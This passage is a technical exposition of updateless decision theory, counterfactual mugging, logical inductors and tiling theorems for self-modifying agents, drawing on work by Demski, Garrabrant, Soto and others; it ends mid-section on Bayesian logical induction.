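The BRIA that pays in XOR blackmail is dynamically inconsistent. Such an agent can foresee that new information will lead it to make a choice it would now pay to prevent. Bounded agents are especially prone to this because they learn from their own thinking as well as from observation.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the standard example, Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid after heads, and gives you $100 if so and nothing if not.

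Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of 1/2 × (−$10) + 1/2 × $100 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying loses $10. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay at that point, though they would have agreed to pay beforehand. An updating agent that hears of the game before the toss would pay up to $45 to bind itself, for instance through a contract that fines it $20 for refusing.

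Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), using $100 and $10,000, and considered a contract of this kind. But in his version you learn of the game only after you have lost the coin toss, when it is too late to sign a contract. He asked whether you should pay anyway.

A LessWrong commenter proposed a symmetric version that strengthens the case for paying. Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, then gives you $100 if you would also have paid after the other result. An agent that cares only about the result it has seen refuses and gets nothing, while one that would pay after either result always ends up with $90.

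### Two versions of updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed an agent that never makes the update. The agent treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. For each action it could return on a given observation, it considers how the whole program would then run. In counterfactual mugging, the program calls the procedure after heads, and Omega's prediction reproduces the same call after tails, so the agent's answer affects both branches.

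An updating agent that observes o picks the action a with the highest E(u | o, and I take a), where u is utility. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, drops the observation from the condition:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here π* is the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions. The condition means "when I observe o, I take a", and the expectation uses the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before observing anything. After heads, the formula still gives $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays without needing a contract.

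Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment, so Omega can be an imperfect predictor. With these stakes, the probability of that prediction has to rise by more than 10 percentage points, because paying costs $10 in one branch and improves the chance of getting $100 in the other.

An updateless agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red, and a standard scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior answers 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, as a Bayesian would. The answer after one sequence of draws doesn't affect the score after another, so the agent loses nothing by treating each sequence separately.

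UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and responses to different observations can fail to fit together. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π).

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that calculating the best policy does not depend on the observation. The agent can do the calculation once, remember the policy and look up its response each time.

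Both formulas require probabilities for what would follow if the agent's program returned a given output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them, and described logical uncertainty as an open problem.

### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's second obstacle, from the same 2017 post as the five-and-ten example, is a version of counterfactual mugging for logical inductors. Each day there is a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b when it chooses to take 5 or 10. A predictor with its own logical inductor, Q, has far more computing power but learns each bit much later. It can also work out exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of b. The utility is

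U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 given b = 0)) / 1000.

When b is 1, the agent therefore gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had b been 0. The agent has four possible policies:

| Action if b = 0 | Action if b = 1 | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
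| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

A logical-inductor agent that explores settles on the first row. On days when b is 0, there is no bonus, so taking 10 is better than taking 5. On days when b is 1, taking 10 is still better, because the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with the other bit, and today's action doesn't change that. Apart from its exploration, the agent therefore always takes 10 and averages 0.010, less than a fifth of the last row's average.

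In the earlier Newcomb example, the agent went wrong because the market couldn't predict its exploration. This predictor can, so the agent goes wrong here only because it knows b. If it didn't know b either, the predictor would foresee each time it explored by taking 5, and the agent would average 0.055 on those occasions, so it would learn to take 5. (Garrabrant's post has 10 here, but his explanation implies 5.) Learning b therefore leaves the agent 0.045 a day worse off.

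Suppose the agent can commit itself before it learns b. If it estimates the effects of a commitment correctly, it will bind its later self to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. It would give up as much as 0.0475 to be able to do this, so it does not tile.

This is consistent with the self-trust theorems. The later self is right that taking 10 brings 0.005 more once b is known, and the earlier self agrees. They disagree about the choice because the earlier self also counts the effect on the branch with the other bit, so it can trust the later self's estimates without trusting its decisions.

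A tiling theorem also cannot easily exclude this problem as unfair. In the environment that punished the predicted action, a rewritten agent did better because it differed from its old program. Here the payoff depends only on what the agent does, or would do, for each value of b, so any program with the same policy would receive the same payoff. Eisenstat's theorem avoids such cases because its utility function takes only actual actions as input.

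Garrabrant thinks the pattern is common, though the example is contrived. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even if this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players likewise have to consider how they would have played the hands they don't hold.

### No prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could solve the hidden-bit problem with either version of UDT. It would go back to its prior, in which b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and find the last row of the table.

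Whether to pay Omega then depends on the prior. A reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega with his coin. If No-mega gives $100, a policy of paying Omega is worth 45 × (1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 31%. Most people would put p far lower once Omega has appeared and No-mega has not, but an agent with a strange enough prior would refuse.

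A logical inductor has no suitable prior. A Bayesian's current beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has observed, so it can still use that one prior to assess every possible observation. An inductor's prices change because traders win and lose money, and in general today's prices can't be obtained by conditioning an earlier set. The agent could still consult its prices from an early day, but the logical induction criterion allows any prices on a finite number of days. Demski and colleagues call such early judgements "basically arbitrary". For example, an inductor might give No-mega a probability of 90% on day 3.

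Demski tried a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs its inductor to an earlier day, f(n), and uses that day's prices to choose a policy, which is a program that reads the much better prices of day n and returns an action. Suppose Omega's coin is a mathematical fact that the market can settle by day n but not by day f(n). The market on day f(n) gives each answer a probability of about one half, so the agent learns to choose a policy of paying.

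Choosing f is difficult. If f grows quickly, the early market's prices will already reflect many of the facts that the agent should ignore. If f grows slowly, the agent picks its policy using a cruder market and takes longer to become sensible. Demski found no principled way to set f and called the method "a dirty trick". A commenter suggested using an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. The reply was that each extra layer protects the agent from knowing too much, but bases the first decision on a less informed market.

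Policy selection is attractive for tiling because, Demski thinks, a consistency result is probably provable. Instead of replacing itself with another fast program, a policy could use the inductor to find out what that program would do, and then do the same. But the agent would have to keep the policy its early market chose. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still not want to change itself.

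Another candidate for the missing prior is a universal inductor, a logical inductor that is given no proofs and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. When conditioned on the theorems of arithmetic one after another, it behaves like a logical inductor over arithmetic. However, *Doubts about Updatelessness* shows that, given enough initial digits of a constant such as π, its limiting beliefs assign high probability to the correct value of a distant digit that was not given. If Omega uses that digit as its coin, an agent with these beliefs as its prior is already almost certain of the result, and it will not pay for a benefit in a world it considers almost impossible.

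### How updateless an agent should be

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness for logical inductors, doubts that any repair will be fully satisfactory. Suppose an agent may one day face counterfactual mugging over whether the trillionth digit of π is even. It has the usual reasons to learn mathematics, but it also has a reason not to compute this digit, because once it knew the digit, its choices would serve only the world it turned out to be in. The same conflict arises for every fact it could compute, and Soto sees no general rule for settling it.

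Soto argues that an agent can't solve this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on that, the agent would be updateless and would be relying on the bad judgement of its early self.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant. He argued that learning means responding to information as one's past self would have wanted, and that an agent that does this can't be harmed by knowing more unless somebody punishes it specifically for knowing. This argument is convincing for an agent that can find the best policy according to its prior without learning anything, but a bounded agent has to think to find that policy, and the results of its thinking are new information.

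Soto's other main argument concerns conflict between agents. In the game of Chicken, each player can be aggressive or yield. An aggressive player wins against one who yields, but if both are aggressive, both get the worst outcome. A player who waits to see what the other does can avoid a clash, but an opponent who knows this will be aggressive and win. Each player therefore has a reason to commit first, even before thinking carefully about the other, since it may then learn that the other will not yield. If two updateless agents both start by believing that opponents usually yield, both may commit to aggression and collide. Soto was answering the claim that superintelligent AIs would avoid such conflicts by being updateless. He thought it less likely than not that most of them would converge on the same degree of updatelessness or coordinate easily.

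Some defenders accept that an agent should not be bound forever by its first beliefs. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, considers agents that have failed to conceive of some relevant possibility. On becoming aware of it, such an agent revises its prior to include it and reconsiders its commitments from the revised prior, rather than simply updating on everything it has seen. Soto regards this as a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial, and thinks the trade-off remains. A commenter replied that if the agent has specific reasons to expect harm from the method, applying the method can itself lead the agent to abandon it, and that without such reasons the expectation of harm is arbitrary.

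*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) opens with a case in which a classic UDT agent keeps losing money. Omega returns every week to ask for $10, explaining that it is still using the first week's coin toss. The agent has known since the first week that the coin landed heads, but its prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so it pays every time and loses $520 in a year.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers two ways to reduce an agent's need for updatelessness. One is to reject some mathematical muggings as unfair. Omega has to alter an agent's calculations to find out what the agent would do if a digit of π were different. An inductor's traders compute the digit in countless ways, some of them disguised. If Omega misses the disguised calculations, the agent may realise that it is in a simulation and agree to pay, whereas an agent with more transparent traders is fooled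 and refuses. Omega then rewards only the first agent, because of how it thinks. This objection does not apply to Garrabrant's example, because his bits are independent of the axioms of arithmetic and the predictor can change one without affecting any other mathematics.

The second way is to update on whatever the predictor holds fixed. Suppose Omega will pay $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time. If it ignores the clue and always pays, it averages 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.50. If it pays only when the clue is 1, it averages

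1/2 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

The agent does better by looking at the clue, as long as Omega keeps the clue fixed when it imagines the other value of the bit. If Omega would change the clue to match, the agent should choose its policy before looking. Similarly, in Garrabrant's problem the agent can safely learn everything except b before choosing a policy, but there b is a separate, labelled input. An agent that learns by computing would have to judge, before knowing the results, which of them a predictor might vary.

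## Tiling theorems for updateless agents

An updateless agent gives the response that its prior would have committed it to in advance. It should therefore have no use for commitments, so one would expect it to tile. But when Demski wrote *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in August 2024, he knew of no theorem proving this and called it only a conjecture. Demski and colleagues then offered one theorem for UDT 1.1 and two for UDT 1.0, which they describe as mathematical sketches. The agent in these theorems has a fixed prior that obeys the ordinary rules of probability, so the theorems don't address how to find a prior for a bounded agent.

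### Rewrites as changes to a policy

A policy-point pairs an observation with the policy's response to it. The observation includes anything the agent remembers. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to contain certain policy-points. Each self-modifying action m has a counterpart, m̂, that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, if m is a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot pretending to do so.

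Suppose the robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday and pay a bill on Tuesday, but the rewiring forces it to refuse on Tuesday. To find out what the robot will do, we replace the rewiring with the pretence and the payment with a refusal. The new policy behaves the same way without any rewiring. If it still contained a self-modifying action, we would repeat the step until none was left. The result is the effective policy, eff(π).

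The procedure has to end in one policy. If Monday's and Tuesday's actions rewrote each other, the result would depend on which action you replaced first. Demski and colleagues exclude such decision problems, which in effect stops a rewrite from changing the past. They are not convinced this is the best treatment, partly because it makes every rewrite certain to work.

A rewrite in this formalism can only force particular responses, such as "refuse on Tuesday". It can't install a better search method and let that method determine the response. The trustor therefore always knows exactly what it would put in the trustee's place, even if it can't predict the trustee. Eisenstat's theorem had a similar limit, since it required the rival program's actions to be predictable in advance.

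### Theorem 1: choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.1 picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. The theorem for it needs one assumption, Policy Fairness:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π* = π₁) = E(u | π* = π₂).

In words, the agent expects the same utility from any two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour. A tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, as the environment that punished the predicted action showed. An environment can fairly punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

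Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). To prove this, let π be any policy that contains a self-modifying action. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. The agent can do equally well without rewriting itself by following eff(π) from the start.

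The proof also shows why the theorem can't establish a strict preference against self-modification. Every self-modifying policy does exactly as well as some policy without the rewrite, so the agent would have a reason to avoid rewriting itself only if doing so had a cost, such as the price of solder.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because no agent-moment in it trusts another. A single maximisation settles every response, and an agent that repeated the calculation at each decision would still not be reasoning about its other decisions. A powerful agent also could not work this way, because even 30 yes-or-no choices would require comparing more than a billion policies. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust choices it has not worked out, so UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately and is uncertain about the others, is the more interesting case.

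### The two-button game

An agent can lose money by choosing separately, as in the following game. You ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is now the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 has to guess what its other instance does. Let q be its probability that the other instance presses red, and suppose its own choice is no evidence about the other's. Pressing green is then worth 10 × (1 − q) dollars and pressing red is worth 5 × q dollars, so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3.

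Now suppose the agent can also press green while rewriting itself so that its other instance must press green. This option is worth $10 if the rewrite counts as a fair substitute for the choice.

| Probability that the other instance presses red | Press red | Press green | Press green and force green on the other instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
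| 0.1 | $0.50 | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| 0 | $0.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

In the top row, the agent presses red and would rather force green on its other instance, so UDT 1.0 does not tile here. The agent also prefers the rewrite in the next two rows, although it already presses green. In the third row, it would pay up to a dollar to remove a 10% doubt about itself.

The trouble disappears if the agent is sure that both instances will press the same button, since green is then worth $10 and red $5. It also disappears if the two occasions look identical to the agent, because one response then covers both.

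### Theorem 2: assuming good coordination

The simplest way to get a theorem for UDT 1.0 is to exclude such games. Policy Coordination states that, for any policy π:

if E(u | π* = π) ≥ E(u | π* = the agent's actual policy),

then, for every observation o, E(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o) = the agent's actual response to o).

The assumption is that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent judges it separately. The agent therefore can't have responses that each look best separately but together form an inferior policy. In the top row of the table, "green both times" is the best policy, yet pressing green looks worse than pressing red, so the game violates the assumption.

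According to Theorem 2, if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never ranks a self-modifying action strictly above every action that leaves its policy unchanged. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that on some observation o the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every action that isn't self-modifying. It then takes a self-modifying action.
2. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is exactly as good as the policy itself.
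3. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to o must look at least as good as the agent's actual response.
4. But the effective policy's response is not self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues say that too much depends on the coordination assumption here. The agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good, not from anything about how it makes decisions.

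The game shows how strong the Policy Coordination assumption is. In the third row, the agent has only a 10% doubt and would press green if it couldn't rewrite itself. When it can, it chooses the rewrite, which leads to green both times and is worth $10. Pressing green both times without a rewrite is an equally good policy, but the agent values pressing green without the rewrite at only $9. Policy Coordination therefore fails in this row too, so the assumption rules out ordinary self-doubt as well as bad coordination.

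### The assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 is an attempt to derive the agent's trust from its knowledge of its own decision rule. Work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen did during an internship at MIRI inspired the approach. The theorem has five assumptions, which counterfactual mugging can illustrate. Let o be the moment before Omega tosses the coin, when the agent can wait or rewrite itself so that it will pay. Let o′ be the moment after the coin lands heads, when Omega asks for the $10. An updating agent would pay up to $45 for the rewrite.

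Under the first assumption, Limited Self-Modification, each self-modifying action m forces exactly one response, ac(m), to one observation, ob(m). The forced response can't be self-modifying, and m can't change the agent's response to the observation on which the agent takes m. This excludes chains in which each self-modification triggers another.

Fine-Grained Fairness gives the value of the rewrite:

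E(u | π*(o) = m) = E(u | π*(o) = m̂ and π*(ob(m)) = ac(m)).

The agent must assign the same value to rewriting itself to pay as to pretending to rewrite itself and then paying anyway. In the example, both are worth $45.

The other three assumptions concern the agent's beliefs about its own choices, and they depend on the difference between naming an action and describing it, as Eisenstat's theorem did. "Pay" is a name, and "whatever looks best to me" is a description. For named actions a and b, write

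V(a, b) = E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = b).

Let N be the set of actions at o that are not self-modifying. The theorem uses two descriptions of the response to o′:

- D is the response b with the highest value of E(u | π*(o′) = b). It looks best when the agent considers that response separately.
- J is the response b with the highest V(a, b) when the agent combines each b with the best a in N. It belongs to the best pair of actions.

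Knowledge of Decision Procedure states that P(π*(o′) = D) = 1. The agent is certain that its later self will follow the UDT 1.0 rule and take whichever response looks best, but it doesn't have to know which response that will be.

Action Coordination states that P(D = J) = 1, meaning the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. In counterfactual mugging, paying fits both descriptions. In the top row of the two-button table, D is red and J is green, so the assumption fails.

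Faith in Joint Argmax takes its name from "argmax", the mathematical term for the option at which some quantity is highest. It states:

max over a in N of E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = J) ≥ max over a in N and all b of V(a, b).

The right side is the value of the best pair of named actions. The left side is the value when the agent names its first action but only describes its second. The assumption is that the agent values the description at least as much as the best name. Demski and colleagues require this for every set of actions, but their proof uses it only for N.

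### The proof

Theorem 3 states that, under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Take any such action m at observation o. Let o′ be the observation whose response it changes and c the response it forces. (The published proof calls Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination by what seem to be earlier names, "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination".)

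1. By Limited Self-Modification, m changes only the response to o′. By Fine-Grained Fairness, E(u | π*(o) = m) = V(m̂, c).
2. The twin m̂ is one of the actions in N, so V(m̂, c) is at most the maximum of V(a, c) over a in N.
3. That maximum can only stay the same or increase if the agent may also replace c with any other response b. It is therefore at most the maximum of V(a, b) over all a in N and all b.
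4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, this is at most the maximum over a in N of E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = J).
5. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that J and D are the same response, so D can replace J without changing the value.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that its response to o′ will be D. Supposing it adds nothing, and what remains is the maximum over a in N of E(u | π*(o) = a).

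So the rewrite is worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. In counterfactual mugging, the agent expects $45 whether it rewrites itself or waits, because it is certain that its later self will do what looks best under the prior. The updateless agent therefore has no reason to pay for a commitment.

The only trustee response that the proof specifies is the one that the rewrite would force. Demski and colleagues therefore call the result Vingean, meaning that the agent trusts its later choice because of the rule that produces it.

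An appendix gives an earlier version of the theorem with a stronger conclusion, that a self-modifying action is never better than its own harmless twin. This version assumes that learning any one of the agent's other responses would never change which response looks best now. The two-button game violates this assumption even when the agent is certain that both instances will press green, because an instance that learned the other had pressed red should press red too. Action Coordination allows this case because green looks best both on its own and as part of the best pair. The authors consider the main version an improvement.

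### How much faith the theorem requires

In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that proving tiling results should include checking what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true. Of these assumptions, Faith in Joint Argmax is the easiest to break.

Suppose the agent will later choose between A and B. Under its prior, taking A is worth 0.5 and taking B is worth 0.7. It is certain that it will take whichever looks best, but it hasn't worked out how the comparison will end, and it gives each answer an even chance. "Whatever I will judge best" is then worth

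0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6.

The best named action is worth 0.7, so the assumption fails. If the agent can rewrite itself to take B, then under Fine-Grained Fairness the rewrite has a value of 0.7, and the agent prefers it to leaving its later self free to choose.

The rewrite gains nothing, because the later self applies the same rule to the same prior, finds that 0.7 is more than 0.5, and takes B anyway. The agent would give up as much as 0.1 to remove a doubt about its own arithmetic.

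*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* points out that the proof uses this assumption only once, and that the other steps pass on any shortfall without enlarging it. For example, if the description is worth at most 0.1 less than the best name, the agent can prefer a rewrite by at most 0.1.

Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is rather strong. The agent could know that a maximisation returns the highest-valued option without knowing what that value is. But the theorem also requires the agent to value the result at 0.7 or more before it knows that the result is B. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent need not know its future actions, but its estimate of their value must be as good as if it did.

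The violation is worse for an agent whose beliefs obey the ordinary rules of probability. Once the agent is certain that it will take whatever looks best, the value it assigns to "whatever looks best" is the average value of the actions it might take, weighted by their probabilities. This average can equal the value of the best action only if every worse action has probability zero. The agent can therefore be uncertain only between equally good actions, and if there is a single best action, it must be certain that it will take it. In the two-button game, only the bottom row of the table meets this condition.

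Ties may be more common than they sound. Someone who trusts a strong chess program may expect it to win with any of five moves, given that it chose that move. This trust depends on the program's ability to work out things that the person can't. But in Theorem 3, the later self has the same prior and rule as the earlier one, so its choice contains no new judgement that would make the options equally good.

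Certainty also causes a technical problem, because the theorem needs conditional values for both A and B, and an agent that is certain to take B has no well-defined conditional value for A. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) discusses a standard remedy for evidential agents, which is to give every action a small probability and then let that probability shrink to zero. Theorem 3 makes sense when read this way, but only in the limit. If there is a 1% chance that its later self will refuse Omega by mistake, the agent values waiting at $44.55, so it would pay up to 45 cents for a rewrite that is certain to work.

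A bounded agent's beliefs don't have to obey the averaging rule exactly, so the agent might give the description its full value without knowing which action the description picks out. Showing that the agent would do so requires a separate argument.

### Expectations about expectations

The descriptions D and J contain expectations, and the assumptions place them inside further expectations and probabilities. The agent therefore needs accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The authors list this requirement as another weakness of the proof.

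Exact self-knowledge of this kind can be impossible, as with sentences about a logical inductor's own prices. Suppose an action yields utility 1 if the agent expects less than 0.5 from it, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows its own expectations cannot consistently assign this action an expected utility.

Demski and colleagues suggest using the probabilistic logic of Christiano and others, which avoids such contradictions by letting a system know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error. Substituting this logic would not be simple, because Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure require certainty about which action has the higher value, and when two values are nearly equal, even a tiny error can change which action seems better. They also note that Christiano's system is not computationally feasible, so a theorem based on it would still be somewhat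 unrealistic.

### Whether a rewrite is as good as a choice

Fine-Grained Fairness has a requirement that Policy Fairness lacks, even though it looks like a weaker version. Policy Fairness compares complete policies, whereas in Fine-Grained Fairness the agent supposes only one or two of its actions and has to estimate everything else, including its other choices and those of similar agents. The equation holds only if the agent would infer the same things about all of these from a decision to rewrite itself as from the later choice.

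The proof needs only half of the equation, that the rewrite is worth no more than the choice it replaces. The agent has a reason to rewrite itself only if the rewrite is worth more. For example, a forced chess move may well be worse than the same move chosen by a program that has thought about it, but that gives no one a reason to force the move.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes such a case. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose an updateless agent or a program that never pays. She thinks Bob has a 50% chance of choosing an updateless agent, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice. Neither side can observe or predict the other's choice.

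Alice's updateless successor would reason that if it pays, there is a 50% chance that its counterpart pays too, so its expected gain is 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. If it refuses, its expected gain is about zero. It therefore pays, and so does Bob's successor.

But Alice believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's side. She expects $5 from Bob's side either way, so she expects to get $4 with the updateless agent and $5 with the program that never pays. She chooses the program. Fine-Grained Fairness would have required her to value choosing the program as if her updateless successor had refused to pay, which is worth about $0.

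The payoffs in this example depend only on who pays, so nobody is punished for how they think. *Coherent Care* defines a decision problem as something that can call an agent's decision procedure but can't read its source code, and the game also fits that definition. The environment can therefore be fair in the usual sense while Fine-Grained Fairness fails.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that the reasoning about Alice, who follows evidential decision theory, also applies to an updateless agent choosing its successor, because the agent's decisions and its successor's may correlate with different things. Demski replied that ruling this out requires the "big assumption" that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that forces it. He still thought a defence of UDT should be expected to need this kind of assumption, since a decision and a rewrite that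 enforces it differ only in how the agent arrives at the same policy.

The commenter agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample, but doubted that it is usually true. Suppose a person decides whether to program an early AI to take a certain action, and a superintelligence descended from that AI faces the same decision a thousand years later. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the superintelligence's probably correlates with those of other superintelligences. The objection is serious when the trustor and the trustee differ greatly in ability, as they do in most of the cases that motivate the research. It is weaker when they are the same program a few seconds apart.

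Demski would also count it as a success if UDT failed to tile but chose a sensible successor in situations where the assumption is false. He thought it quite plausible that UDT itself needs to be generalised.

### Traps with more than two choices

The authors call their restrictions on self-modification obviously severe, and a version of the button game with three instances of the agent shows what depends on them. The agent gets $10 if all three instances press green, $5 if all three press red, and nothing otherwise. Suppose each instance is certain that the other two will press red, apart from independent slips whose probability shrinks to zero.

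Each instance then presses red and expects $5. If it pressed green and forced green on one other instance, the third would still press red and the agent would get nothing, so no single rewrite is attractive. Action Coordination holds because, with the third instance pressing red, the other two do best by both pressing red. Faith in Joint Argmax also holds, since the agent correctly values "whatever I will judge best" at $5. If rewrites are fair substitutes for choices, all five assumptions are true, and so is the theorem's conclusion that the agent does not prefer any rewrite it can make.

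But the agent would accept a rewrite that forced both other instances to choose green, because it would then get $10. Only Limited Self-Modification prevents this. Action Coordination compares two responses at a time, so it doesn't rule out cases where three must change together. A real change to an agent's source code could alter thousands of responses at once, and a theorem that allowed such changes would need a coordination assumption that covers all of them.

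## Giving a bounded agent a prior it can be updateless about

The theorems for updateless agents take the prior as given, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior. Demski and colleagues end *Understanding Trust* with proposals for fixing this. The proposals are conjectures and partial constructions, and no tiling theorem in the paper follows from them.

### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

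A bad prior does less harm if the agent can still use better information that arrives later. Demski and colleagues modify counterfactual mugging to work out when an updateless agent would use such information. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent initially considers every bias equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses before the toss that counts. As before, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, pays $100 if the agent would have paid after heads.

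The best policy depends on what Omega imagines when it works out what the agent would have done. In Version A, Omega keeps the demonstration tosses as they were and imagines only that the last toss landed heads. If p is the probability of heads given the demonstrations, paying is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 100 − 110p

dollars, so the agent should pay if p is below 10/11. When all biases start out equally likely, the probability of another head after n heads in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent should therefore pay after eight heads in a row, when p is 9/10, and refuse after ten, when p is 11/12. After nine it is indifferent.

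In Version B, Omega also imagines the demonstrations afresh. It pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of handing over the $10, counting all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. Now the agent should pay even after ten heads. Under the prior, eleven heads in a row have probability 1/12, so a policy of paying after ten heads costs $10 × 1/12, or about $0.83. If the last toss lands heads, the ten before it were also heads with probability 1/6, so this policy raises the chance of the prize by 1/6 whenever the last toss lands tails. That is worth 1/2 × 1/6 × $100, or about $8.33. In Version A, the same policy earns the $100 only when ten heads precede a tail, which has probability 1/132. The prize is then worth about $0.76, which is less than the $0.83 cost.

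An updateless agent thus uses the demonstrations when Omega holds them fixed and ignores them otherwise. Demski and colleagues want a bounded agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way.

### When the agent can judge a branch by itself

To generalise the example, they split expected utility into branches. Let φ be a statement about the agent's policy, such as "after ten heads, I pay", and let o range over a set of observations of which exactly one will occur. Then:

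E(u | φ) = sum over all o of p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o).

Suppose φ concerns the agent's response to one observation, o₁. The agent will behave in that branch as if it had updated on o₁ if two conditions hold:

- φ has a negligible effect on the expected utility of every other branch.
- φ has a negligible effect on the probability of every branch.

Only E(u | φ, o₁) then varies with the agent's choice, so the response that maximises the whole sum is also the best response for an agent that has updated. In Version A, the branches for different demonstrations meet both conditions. Version B violates the first, because paying after ten heads also improves the payoff after other demonstrations. XOR blackmail violates the second, because with a 1% risk of disaster, an agent that refuses to pay has a 1% chance of receiving the letter and an agent that pays has a 99% chance.

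The less probable a branch is, the smaller an effect on other branches must be to count as negligible. If o₁ has probability 0.001 and the right choice there is worth $10, that choice adds one cent to the expected total, and a two-cent effect on other branches outweighs it. A bounded agent could reach an enormous number of belief states, most of them far less probable than o₁. If its prior is even slightly wrong about how the branches are connected, the error could outweigh everything the agent has learned.

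### Belief states as observations

These conditions assume a list of possible observations, but it is not obvious what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues use the agent's full belief state, meaning its whole list of prices. A policy then assigns an action to every possible price list.

To compare policies, the agent needs probabilities for the lists, but the lists are too long for the market to price. Suppose the market prices 1,000 sentences today, none longer than 200 characters. A sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices must contain at least 1,000 numbers, so it is much longer than any sentence on the market. Waiting doesn't help, because the list grows along with the market.

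An inductor's implied beliefs about sentences it hasn't priced may be worthless. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) considers an inductor that predicts an endless sequence of bits. After some time, it has reasonable probabilities for the early bits and for bits in easily computed positions, such as the 1,000th and the 10,000th. Its beliefs about other distant bits may be garbage, which is a problem if a later self defers to them.

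### Bayesian logical induction

In unpublished work that *Understanding Trust* describes, Eisenstat found a way to assign the missing probabilities so that each day's price changes become a Bayesian update. The construction turns a logical inductor Q whose prices exactly obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" into a new inductor P. The universal inductor that *Universal Inductors* defines is roughly of this kind.

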